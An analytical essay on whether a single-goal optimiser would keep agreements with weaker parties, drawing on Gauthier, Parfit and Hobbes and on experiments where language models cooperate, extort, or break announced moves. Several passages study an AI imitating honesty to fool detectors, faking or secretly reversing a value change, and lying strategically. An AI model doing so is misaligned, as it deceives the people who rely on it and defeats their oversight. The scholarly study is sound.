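In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered a similar case, in which rational creatures live among people but are too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but that justice, strictly speaking, wouldn't restrain people in dealing with them. Many readers find this shocking, because robbing those who can't defend themselves seems especially unjust. The problem is worse with pebble-sorters, because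 they have no humanity, in Hume's sense, to restrain them.

Defenders of the argument from cooperation can reply that an optimiser rarely knows who will matter to it later. A baby may grow up to manage a quarry, and a weak village may gain strong allies. This gives a cautious pebble-sorter some reason to treat everyone well. But it would weigh each person's possible future usefulness against the gravel, and would choose the gravel over a dying hermit who lived on a rich seam.

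So cooperation gives the pebble-sorter a reason to behave morally mainly when it deals with rough equals. Morality matters at least as much when the parties are unequal, but cooperation then no longer gives the pebble-sorter a reason to behave morally.

### Experiments with learning agents

These calculations all assume that the players already know which behaviour benefits them most. Researchers have also tested artificial agents that have to learn how to treat one another, and language models that have to work this out from a description of the game.

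Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells. Each pair of positions gave each agent a random reward, independent of the other's. The first agent, which represented a human, learned how best to move as if it were alone. The second, which represented a powerful AI, then learned how best to move while the first kept to what it had learned. Harris and simonsdsuo repeated this for many sets of rewards and measured how good each pair of positions was for each agent on average.

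Although the agents' goals were unrelated, pairs of positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The correlation was −0.54 for agents that cared mostly about the near future and −0.32 for agents that looked far ahead (−1 would be perfect opposition). In an earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells, this opposition disappeared only when the agents' goals had a correlation of about 0.2.

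Harris and simonsdsuo then stopped the agents from sharing a cell. This made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way. Far-sighted agents became more opposed, because the second agent's best positions were now those from which it could trap the first in a dead-end corridor, even though thwarting the first agent was not one of its goals.

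This supports the worry that a farmer and a pebble-sorter may end up fighting over a river. But the agents in the maze could not trade, make promises or punish each other, and the first agent never adjusted to the second. The experiment shows that unrelated goals can produce opposed interests, but not whether agents that could bargain would handle that conflict peacefully.

It also measures how useful positions are, not what agents will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses this distinction to challenge Bostrom's claim that certain instrumental values would help with nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It argues that even if power would help with most goals, agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. This is a good reply for most people and perhaps for many machines, but it doesn't help much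 with a pebble-sorter, which has only one goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the usefulness of power is a better guide to what artificial agents will do if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The villagers would also have the least to bargain with under those conditions.

In more recent experiments, the agents can respond to each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to earn as much as they could for themselves in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The agents played half of their games against another learner and half against a simple program with a randomly chosen strategy, and they had to work out during play which kind of opponent they faced. These agents learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting,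 and so did agents that knew from the start whom they were facing.

An agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy adapts to what it sees, so its opponent can extort cooperation from it. Weis and colleagues showed this by training one adaptable agent, stopping its training, and then training a second agent against it. The second agent learned to steer the first into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. The experiment is fairly close to the case of the pebble-sorter, because the agents started with no human values and never acquired any. The agents were equally powerful, and the first agent, which couldn't learn to push back, fared badly.

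Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to make cooperation more rewarding. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Yudkowsky's. In some versions, the models played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, or played changing partners whose records they could see. In others, they could hand their decision to a mediator or sign a contract that made payments depend on what each player did. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation where the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

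| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, own records visible | 32% | Not tested |
| Changing partners, fuller records visible | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition made the models more cooperative when they had such an arrangement and less cooperative when they did not. The models' explanations for their choices were mostly about their own points. This is close to what the argument from cooperation predicts for selfish optimisers, although language models may have picked up human habits of cooperation from the writing they learn from.

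Reputation worked less well for the models than in theory, where it can support full cooperation. The models did slightly worse with fuller records of players' past behaviour, although these should help them tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

More information can also harm cooperation when the partner stays the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports tests of seven language models in four games where the models knew that another round was very likely. The probability was, for instance, 99%, far above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80, and found that the models cooperated less when they could see more. A perfect reasoner could ignore any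 history that didn't help it, so this is a weakness of the players rather than the theory. But it means we can't assume that a real optimiser will find the cooperative solution just because one exists.

Promise-keeping varied even more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose what to do. In groups of copies of a single model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the game and the model. In a game where players share a pool of money and can gain by freeloading, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke almost every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the end, which suggests they learned that honesty was in their interest. GPT-5.2 became less honest in a game where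 everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to accept a lower payoff than the rest. It broke about 10% of its announcements in the first round and at least a third by the fifth, apparently because it had seen that others would volunteer.

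## Whether it is rational to keep agreements when cheating pays

A pebble-sorter that expects to meet the villagers again, or fears what they will tell the next village, has a reason to keep its word. In the one-off exchange of gravel for medicine, it has neither reason. If it breaks its promise to leave the medicine, nobody will ever hear about it, and it will end up with more heaps.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this line of thought to a character he called the Fool. In *Leviathan* (1651), the Fool grants that making agreements is sensible but thinks that breaking them is sometimes rational. Hobbes replied that a society would accept such a person only by mistake, and that nobody can safely rely on other people's mistakes.

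Hume's "sensible knave", in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, is more careful. He is honest as a general rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions", cheating whenever it is safe and profitable. Hume doubted that any argument would satisfy a man who wasn't already repelled by this. He could only point to what the knave was missing, such as peace of mind and a clear conscience, which a pebble-sorter would value only if they helped it sort.

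### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier (1986) tries to give the Fool a better answer in *Morals by Agreement*. He thinks a rational agent should first ask what kind of agent to be. A straight maximiser always does whatever serves its values best at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with agents it believes are also constrained maximisers, even when cheating would serve its values better. With everyone else it acts like a straight maximiser.

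Suppose the villagers are constrained maximisers and can read the pebble-sorter's disposition perfectly. If it is a constrained maximiser too, they leave the gravel, it leaves the medicine, and it gets 3 heaps. If it is a straight maximiser, they leave nothing and it gets 1. It cannot get 5, because the villagers won't leave gravel when they know it would cheat.

A constrained maximiser also cares whether the terms are fair. Gauthier measures each side's concession as a share of the most it could have claimed, and he thinks rational bargainers would choose the split that makes the largest concession as small as possible. If two pebble-sorters can quarry 100 extra stones only by working together, each could claim all 100. An equal split makes each concede half its claim, and any other split makes one of them concede more. Gauthier thinks constrained maximisers would refuse offers that fall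 far short of what this rule would give them.

Gauthier calls real people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Whether a disposition to keep agreements benefits someone then depends on how accurate those judgements are.

### When constraint pays

Gauthier sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and for being exploited at 0. Two agents get *u″* each if they both cooperate and *u′* each if they both refuse, with *u″* larger than *u′*. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser misjudges a straight maximiser and is exploited by it.

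A constrained maximiser gets *u′* unless one of two things happens. It may meet another constrained maximiser and cooperate, which has probability *rp* and gains it *u″* − *u′*. Or a straight maximiser may exploit it, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q* and loses it *u′*. So on average it gets

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straight maximiser gets *u′* unless it meets a constrained maximiser and exploits it, so on average it gets

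*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The constrained maximiser does better when

*rp*(*u″* − *u′*) > *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*,

and dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first part of the right-hand side is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. The second part reflects the risk of meeting cheats, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. If *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the two parts are 2 and 1. Constrained maximisers must then be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. The ratio must exceed about 2.1 if nine in ten agents are constrained, and 11 if only one in ten is.

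The ratio never falls below 2 with these payoffs or those of the gravel exchange. Suppose every villager is a constrained maximiser and would recognise an honest pebble-sorter 80% of the time. A dishonest one then does better if it can fool them more than 40% of the time. A pebble-sorter that had spent years studying the villagers might well manage that.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit points out that it would be best of all to seem trustworthy without being so. Gauthier first answered that people can't keep up the pretence. By Parfit's account, Gauthier later dropped that claim and suggested that the benefits of promising sincerely would still outweigh the disadvantages. Parfit asks what those benefits are if the pretence works, and it's hard to think of any apart from the good conscience that Hume described.

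A related condition applies when the other side can detect an actual plan to cheat. In *Translucent Players* (2016), an agent that cooperates gives up *c* and provides its partner with *b*. Let β be the chance that the partner means to cooperate, and α the chance that it detects a plan to cheat and withdraws. Cooperating brings β*b* − *c* on average, and cheating brings β(1 − α)*b*, so cooperating is better when αβ*b* > *c*. If the pebble-sorter gives up one heap to provide the medicine and the gravel is worth five, αβ must exceed 0.2. This agent needs no constraint against cheating, because cheating would probably lose it the gravel. In Gauthier's harder case, the villagers have already committed themselves, so the agent loses nothing further by cheating.

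### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Suppose the pebble-sorter calculates that it would do better as a constrained maximiser, so it makes itself one. The villagers see this and leave the gravel. Gauthier thinks it is now rational for the pebble-sorter to leave the medicine, because it was rational to acquire the disposition that makes it do so.

Parfit thinks this doesn't follow. He imagines two people alone on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One regularly tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. Ignoring threats was a sensible disposition to acquire, so on Gauthier's view it is rational to keep the coconut and die.

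Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but he later said that an agent needn't stick to a disposition after learning that acquiring it had made its life go worse. Parfit therefore changes the story. Ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so acquiring the disposition has made his life go better overall. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still keep the coconut, even though he would be free within minutes if he handed it over.

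Gauthier could retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still an advantage. It would then be rational for the man to hand over the coconut, but also for the knave to break his promise, because being trustworthy stops being an advantage once the other side has done its part. Parfit's dilemma is serious for Gauthier because a rule strict enough to hold the pebble-sorter to its promise would also require the man on the island to die rather than hand over a coconut.

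In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier calls such acts rational because they come from a useful disposition. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug, but that the acts themselves are irrational.

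Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, traces the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier to their different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, such as making one's life go well, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it. It can then be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Gauthier starts with the rational agent and holds that if its dispositions are rational, so are the choices they lead to. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. He also sees a tension in Gauthier's position, because Gauthier recommends constraint for the reason that it serves an aim.

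McClennen (1988) sides with Gauthier in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan and carries it out, even if a different act looks better when the time comes. An agent that reconsiders at every step can't use plans that require it to keep its word later, so it ends up with less. That is true, but Parfit can accept it. He agrees that the pebble-sorter should become trustworthy if it can, and denies only that leaving the medicine is then rational.

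A pebble-sorter would presumably not care whether philosophers call it rational to keep the agreement. If becoming trustworthy leads to more heaps, it has a reason to become trustworthy, even if that makes it irrational. The villagers get their medicine either way, but they need to know whether the disposition will last until the medicine is delivered.

### What could hold a pebble-sorter to its word

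MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues against Gauthier that a constrained maximiser's cooperation can't be both voluntary and constrained. The disposition to cooperate might be a mechanism, such as a habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it prefers at the time. The agent is then constrained, but MacIntosh thinks it isn't acting voluntarily or rationally when the mechanism takes over. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with others who share that preference. The agent then cooperates voluntarily, but it is no longer constrained, since cooperating is now what best satisfies its preferences.

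MacIntosh also argues, in *Preference's Progress* (1991), that a rational agent will drop the disposition if nothing holds it in place. Agents first form their characters, then assess each other's, and then act. The pebble-sorter's disposition can win it the gravel only while the villagers are deciding whether to leave any. Once they have decided, the disposition can only reduce the number of heaps the pebble-sorter makes. The same reasoning that led it to become a constrained maximiser now leads it to stop being one. The villagers can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the disposition.

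MacIntosh considers a reply on Gauthier's behalf, which is that a truly rational agent would choose what is best overall and so adopt a disposition it won't give up, because an agent that was going to change its mind could never have won the gravel. MacIntosh answers that what is best overall depends on when the agent asks. Before the villagers decide, it is best to be someone who won't cheat, but afterwards it is best to cheat, and he thinks a rational agent has to respond to that change.

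This seems right about an agent that is free to reconsider, but a pebble-sorter may be able to give up that freedom. It could build a machine that releases the medicine when the gravel arrives and that nobody, including itself, can switch off. The villagers would then have to inspect the machine, but they would not need to judge the pebble-sorter's character. MacIntosh would say, correctly, that the pebble-sorter is not choosing to cooperate when the machine releases the medicine, but the sick would still get it.

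His own solution is for the agent to change what it prefers. A pebble-sorter that came to prefer keeping its word with honest partners would leave the medicine and have no reason to regret it afterwards. This leaves open whether that preference would be a new terminal value or still only a way of getting heaps.

Agents could also get such a disposition without choosing it. Moehler (2013), in *The scope of instrumental morality*, discusses Gerald Gaus's view that purely self-interested agents can't reason themselves into following rules for the rules' own sake. Gaus thinks evolution can produce agents who follow rules in this way, because groups that follow rules and punish rule-breakers serve their members' ends better. That may explain why the villagers keep promises, but it doesn't help a pebble-sorter that has already finished evolving, unless somebody redesigns it.

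### When both sides are choosing

Gauthier's calculation treats the share of constrained maximisers as fixed while one agent chooses its disposition. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1993) asks what happens if other agents' dispositions depend on that agent's own. The table illustrates the difficulty with two agents who must each choose a disposition. It shows one agent's average payoff, using the payoffs from Gauthier's example with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2.

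| | Other agent is constrained | Other agent is straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is constrained | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Agent is straight | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Constraint is better for an agent if the other agent is constrained, and worse if it isn't. So neither agent has a reason to change if both are constrained maximisers or both are straight ones. With these numbers, an agent should choose constraint only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. The other agent faces the same choice, and neither can work out from the table what the other will do.

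Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for constrained maximisers who exploit one another by accident. He still concludes that the model applies only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. He finds that two rational agents facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) identifies one such assumption. Besides being good at reading the other, each agent must know how good the other is at it, know that the other knows this, and so on.

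A pebble-sorter arriving in a valley of honest people fits Franssen's description of a single agent fairly well. The villagers grew up keeping promises and didn't work out whether it was in their interest. So Gauthier's argument may work for the pebble-sorter even if it fails for a planet of them, but only because the villagers already have a morality that they didn't get from his argument.

Sobel also questions whether honest agents can always shut cheats out. In his three-person prisoner's dilemma, two constrained maximisers cooperate although they know that the third agent will defect. They get 3 each by cooperating and would get only 2 if everyone defected, so cooperating is still worthwhile for them, and the third agent does better by taking advantage of them. Villagers can refuse to trade gravel with a cheat, for example, but a dam that protects the whole valley from floods also protects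 the cheat.

### Danielson's tournaments

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson tested these ideas with computer programs in his book *Artificial Morality* (1992). His programs played a single prisoner's dilemma, and each could inspect the other's code before moving, so it could base its choice on how its opponent was disposed to choose. Axelrod's programs could learn about each other only from earlier rounds.

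One of his players always cooperates and another always defects. A conditional cooperator, which is close to Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator is more selective. It cooperates only if its opponent would otherwise defect, so it exploits programs that would cooperate anyway.

The table shows what each of the four types earns in one game against each type, including its own, using the payoffs from the gravel exchange.

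| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Both kinds of cooperator do better than the program that always defects, which supports Gauthier's claim that constraint can benefit an agent even in a single game. But the reciprocal cooperator scores highest, and its whole advantage over the conditional cooperator comes from exploiting the program that trusts everyone. Danielson preferred it to Gauthier's more generous conditional cooperator, and still considered it moral in a limited way because it doesn't exploit anyone who cooperates only if it does. Most people would say its priorities are backwards, because they think it especially bad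 to cheat someone who trusts you completely.

Programs that read each other also face a technical problem. If each runs the other's code to predict what it will do, neither finishes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early solutions in which a program cooperated only with exact copies of its own code, so a trivial difference between two programs could prevent cooperation. Later solutions use Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement.

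Suppose two programs each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find a proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove the statement itself. Both therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if their code is quite different.

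This answers part of Franssen's worry. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that one player's unconditional promise to cooperate can't bring about mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but that two promises, each conditional on the other, can make it stable. Rational agents won't necessarily make such promises, though. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any stable outcome of the original game stays stable when the players are programs that can read each other, so two programs that simply defect are still in equilibrium.

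Reading code has also proved hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. Analysing this code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A pebble-sorter's mind would presumably be much harder to read than a short program written for a competition.

### Cooperating with similar reasoners

Agents who think alike may be able to cooperate without inspecting each other. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who care only about their own bank balances receive the same letter. Anyone who replies "C" gives every other player $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. They can't communicate, but they learn from the letter that they were chosen because they think alike.

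Each player gets $5 more by replying "D" (defect), whatever the others do. But if everyone replies "D" they get $5 each, and if everyone replies "C" (cooperate) they get $38 each. Oesterheld recommends "C", because a player who decides to cooperate gets evidence that others who think the same way will too. This evidence needn't be very strong. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it raises the probability that each of the other 19 players cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

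Hofstadter called this way of deciding "superrationality". Its critics reply that the player's choice doesn't cause anyone else's. Writing "D" earns the player $5 more whatever the other 19 have written, and it seems odd to give up $5 for good news about letters already in the post. Oesterheld's best example against them is a game between exact copies, who will certainly all make the same choice, so each can only get $38 or $5. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, and a pebble-sorter might reason either way.

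Oesterheld thinks the argument matters little for dealings on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about what others will do. He applies it to the whole universe, which may be large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little is left. It can reduce suffering slightly further, or do a hundred times as much good by the standards of distant agents with other values. If it helps them, that is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are helping to reduce suffering where they are, even though none of these agents will ever meet.

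A pebble-sorter could reason in the same way. It might spare the valley because beings in other galaxies care about villagers, expecting that some of those beings are sparing gravel for the sake of pebble-sorters. Unlike a bargain with the villagers, this could protect babies and beavers even if they have nothing to offer. But the pebble-sorter must care about heaps it will never see, believe that its choice is linked to the choices of agents with very different values, and know roughly what those agents want. If most of them wanted gravel, the pebble-sorter would have reason to dig.

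### Threats and bargains that nobody made

Gauthier thinks constrained maximisers should follow the principles that everyone would have accepted in a fair bargain, not just keep the agreements they have actually made. Carlsmith objects that a pebble-sorter has no reason to do this. He imagines an eccentric who offers ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button that gives them, for the next four hours, a disposition to tear out some hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" Pressing the button makes sense, but Carlsmith doubts that it makes sense to tear out the hair once the money is safe. Someone who would have accepted the offer but never received it plainly has no reason to tear out their hair.

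So hypothetical agreement can't be enough to bind an agent. Gauthier answers that nobody can hold the ideal bargaining session, and that following its likely results brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may persuade someone who values voluntary association, but a pebble-sorter wants heaps and would need to know how many more it could expect from following those results.

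Carlsmith also points out that the power to bind oneself is as useful for threats as for promises. If the pebble-sorter can commit itself to leaving medicine, it can also commit itself to flooding the valley unless the villagers hand over their gravel, even though the flood would bury the best stones. Gauthier rules out such threats, arguing partly that the threatener wouldn't carry them out, because doing so wouldn't serve its values. Carlsmith finds this strange, since constrained maximisers are supposed to keep promises even when doing so doesn't serve their values at the time.

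Gauthier's other reason is better. Carrying out a threat hurts both sides, so rational agents might all commit in advance to making no threats. But whether an agent would join in depends on what it knows when it chooses. A pebble-sorter might well agree if it didn't know whether it would turn out weak or strong, but it would have much less reason to if it already knew it controlled the river.

Gauthier also holds that nobody may improve their position before a bargain by making others worse off. Without this rule, a pebble-sorter could seize half the valley and then bargain fairly over the rest. Carlsmith can't see why a pure maximiser would accept the rule. Gauthier also applies it only to those the maximiser already means to cooperate with, so it doesn't protect people who are too weak to be worth bargaining with.

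### What this gives a pebble-sorter

Moehler thinks that a purely instrumental morality suits societies whose members share no moral ideals, only an end such as peace. The villagers and the pebble-sorter are a clear example. On Gauthier's argument, the pebble-sorter could keep a fair agreement even after the villagers have gone home and nobody is watching. Fear of being found out would not be enough to make it do that. Keeping agreements in this way covers much of everyday honesty, including paying debts and describing goods truthfully.

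The argument for keeping agreements applies only to partners who can tell an honest pebble-sorter from a dishonest one and who have something it wants. A villager who trusts everybody gets less protection than a suspicious one, because a pebble-sorter gains nothing by restraining itself for someone who would cooperate regardless. The woman with the broken leg in the quarry gets no protection unless rescuing her was part of a bargain or would bring more heaps.

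The protection may also be temporary. A pebble-sorter that had bound itself to one agreement would keep it, but it could choose a different disposition before making the next. If it had learned to imitate honesty well enough to push *p*/*q* below 2, it would do better to imitate honesty than to be honest. The villagers would therefore have to get better at detecting dishonesty as the pebble-sorter got better at hiding it.

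## Whether values adopted as means can become ends

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because overcharging would be bad for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so his honesty has no moral worth. The same goes for a pebble-sorter that keeps its agreements for the sake of its heaps.

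People often begin doing something for one reason and carry on for another. A shopkeeper who was first honest because it was good for business might, after thirty years, be ashamed to cheat a child even on the day he closes the shop for good. If an instrumental value can become a terminal one in this way, a pebble-sorter might start out honest because honesty helps it make heaps, and end up caring about the people it deals with.

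### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a pebble-sorter steals a sleeping traveller's coat to carry gravel in, and the traveller freezes to death. If morality rests on mutual advantage, the pebble-sorter's mistake was to follow a policy that will leave it with fewer heaps of pebbles, because people don't trade with thieves. The traveller's death matters only because it puts other people off trading with the pebble-sorter. That makes the theft the same sort of mistake as digging in a poor quarry, whereas most people would say it was wrong because of what it did to the traveller. The British philosopher H. A. Prichard argued more generally in 1912 that proving to people that their duty will benefit them may make them want to do it, but can't convince them that they ought to.

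The best reply is that the reason for acquiring a motive can differ from what the motive is about. A woman may become a nurse because the job pays well, and a year later sit up all night with a dying patient because he is frightened, without thinking about her wages. Similarly, mutual advantage could explain how a pebble-sorter came to care about travellers, even if it isn't thinking about that advantage when it helps one. The reply works only if the new concern no longer depends on the old reason. The nurse would have to still care about her patient if the hospital stopped paying her, and the pebble-sorter would have to still care about travellers if helping them no longer benefited it.

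### Habit

John Stuart Mill thought values adopted as means often become ends. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that there is "nothing originally more desirable about money than about any heap of glittering pebbles". Money is valuable for what it buys, yet misers want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought people come to take pleasure in money itself because they associate it with the many pleasures it has brought them. He thought people could come to value virtue in the same way. They first value it because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and some later value it for its own sake, as part of their happiness.

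Gauthier hopes that something similar will happen to people who cooperate for mutual advantage. If they gain from doing things together, such as playing in an orchestra, he expects them to start caring about one another.

This requires an agent whose desires depend on what has accompanied its past pleasures. The planner in Yudkowsky's penicillin example instead recalculates the value of penicillin for each patient, so even after giving a thousand doses it would not value the drug for its own sake. A pebble-sorter of this kind could deal honestly for a thousand years and still stop as soon as honesty no longer served its goals.

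No real mind can work everything out afresh, so a pebble-sorter would probably store some of its conclusions as rules, such as "don't cheat the villagers". It might go on following a rule after the reason for it had gone. But Mill also pointed out that people sometimes do from habit what they no longer want to do. A pebble-sorter that kept leaving medicine might be like a man who drives to his old office a week after changing jobs, but doesn't value the place and turns round when he notices.

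A pebble-sorter that could protect its goals from change would accept rules that saved it effort, but would check them from time to time. If it found itself growing fond of the villagers, it would treat the fondness as a fault and correct it, since it might one day lead the pebble-sorter to build fewer heaps. Habit could therefore change the goals of a pebble-sorter only if it didn't notice what was happening or couldn't stop it. Most people are in that position, and Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters may be too.

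### Rewriting one's own values

An optimiser might also change its values on purpose. Earlier, a pebble-sorter refused a drug that would have made it care about the villagers, because it expected to build 600 correct heaps with the drug and 1,000 without it. Now suppose that the villagers can examine minds and won't let anyone into the valley who doesn't care about them. The gravel outside the valley is only enough for 200 heaps. The pebble-sorter now expects to build 600 heaps with the drug and 200 without it, so it takes the drug.

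Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an intelligent machine could often have a reason to change its own values. To have such a reason, it must expect the change to turn out better by its present values. In most cases it can expect this only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what it values.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best course of action may include changing its values, because other agents respond to the values themselves. If kind behaviour were enough to get more heaps, the pebble-sorter could apparently behave kindly and keep its old values. But in the example, the villagers look at the pebble-sorter's mind, so good behaviour alone won't get it into the valley.

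Once the drug has worked, the pebble-sorter would protect the villagers even if the valley ran out of gravel. Like the nurse, it now cares about the villagers for their own sake, even though it became caring for the sake of heaps. It would also go on caring if it later became too strong for anyone to resist, whereas a pebble-sorter has no reason to keep an ordinary bargain once it no longer needs the other side.

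However, the pebble-sorter would adopt only the values that others rewarded, and those needn't include kindness. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, so that a woman called Alice will believe its promise to reward her for treating it nicely. The machine would then care about keeping its promises to Alice without caring about her.

The same method works for threats. A machine that has to agree with someone on how to divide $100 could make itself hate any share below $80, and the other side would probably give in. (If both sides did this, neither would get anything.)

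The machine would not always choose to be honest, either. Miller and colleagues imagine one defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell. Suppose the machine loses 100 if they destroy the castle and 10 if they raid the fields. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal a weak one. It then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attackers learn nothing from its announcements, so they raid the fields and it loses only 10.

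This is the one route that a pebble-sorter guarding its goals might choose for itself, because the change serves those goals. But it would do better if it could fake the change, or hide a program in its mind that would later restore its old values. The changed pebble-sorter wouldn't want them restored, so it would search its own mind for such a program. The villagers would also worry that the change was fake or would be reversed, and the less they trusted it, the less the pebble-sorter would gain from changing. A pebble-sorter that was already far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change.

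Miller and colleagues infer that a machine's values will often depend on its intelligence, because a more intelligent machine will better understand which values make others treat it well. They think this refutes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis that is meant to hold in every environment. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that each combination of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment.

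### Merging two sets of values

Two agents can also change their goals together. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make sure they can trust each other, both adopt a new goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Each expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted than it could make alone.

If the villagers and the pebble-sorter could merge their values like this, the pebble-sorter would take on the villagers' concern for babies and beavers. Bargaining protects them only while the villagers have something to offer, but after a merger the pebble-sorter itself would want to protect the babies and beavers. The villagers, however, would have to start wanting heaps of pebbles for their own sake. People can't easily do that, and they might reasonably think that caring less about their children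 and more about pebbles would make them worse people.

The weights could also leave the weaker side with nothing. Suppose the pebble-sorter is so strong that the merged goal gives 97% of its weight to heaps and 3% to the villagers' welfare. Each field can produce either 10 units of heaps or 10 units of welfare. Using a field for heaps scores 9.7 and using it for welfare scores 0.3, so the merged agent would use every field for heaps, even though it cared about the villagers. The villagers would need a compromise that guaranteed them some of the fields or gave their first few fields much more weight than the rest.

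A pebble-sorter guarding its goals would have its own reasons to worry about agreeing to change them. Miller and colleagues continue their story with a third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless the two allies adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. By the allies' merged values, which count paperclips and thumbtacks equally, war scores 10 and giving in scores 15, so both give in. The machine that used to maximise paperclips has willingly agreed to two changes in its values, and it now aims to get rid of paperclips.

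It could have avoided this by making the first change only with a safeguard that would stop it from accepting any later change that was worse by its original values. A careful pebble-sorter would merge only with that safeguard. The villagers would want a safeguard too, but theirs would have to stop any later change from erasing the pebble-sorter's concern for them.

### Selection

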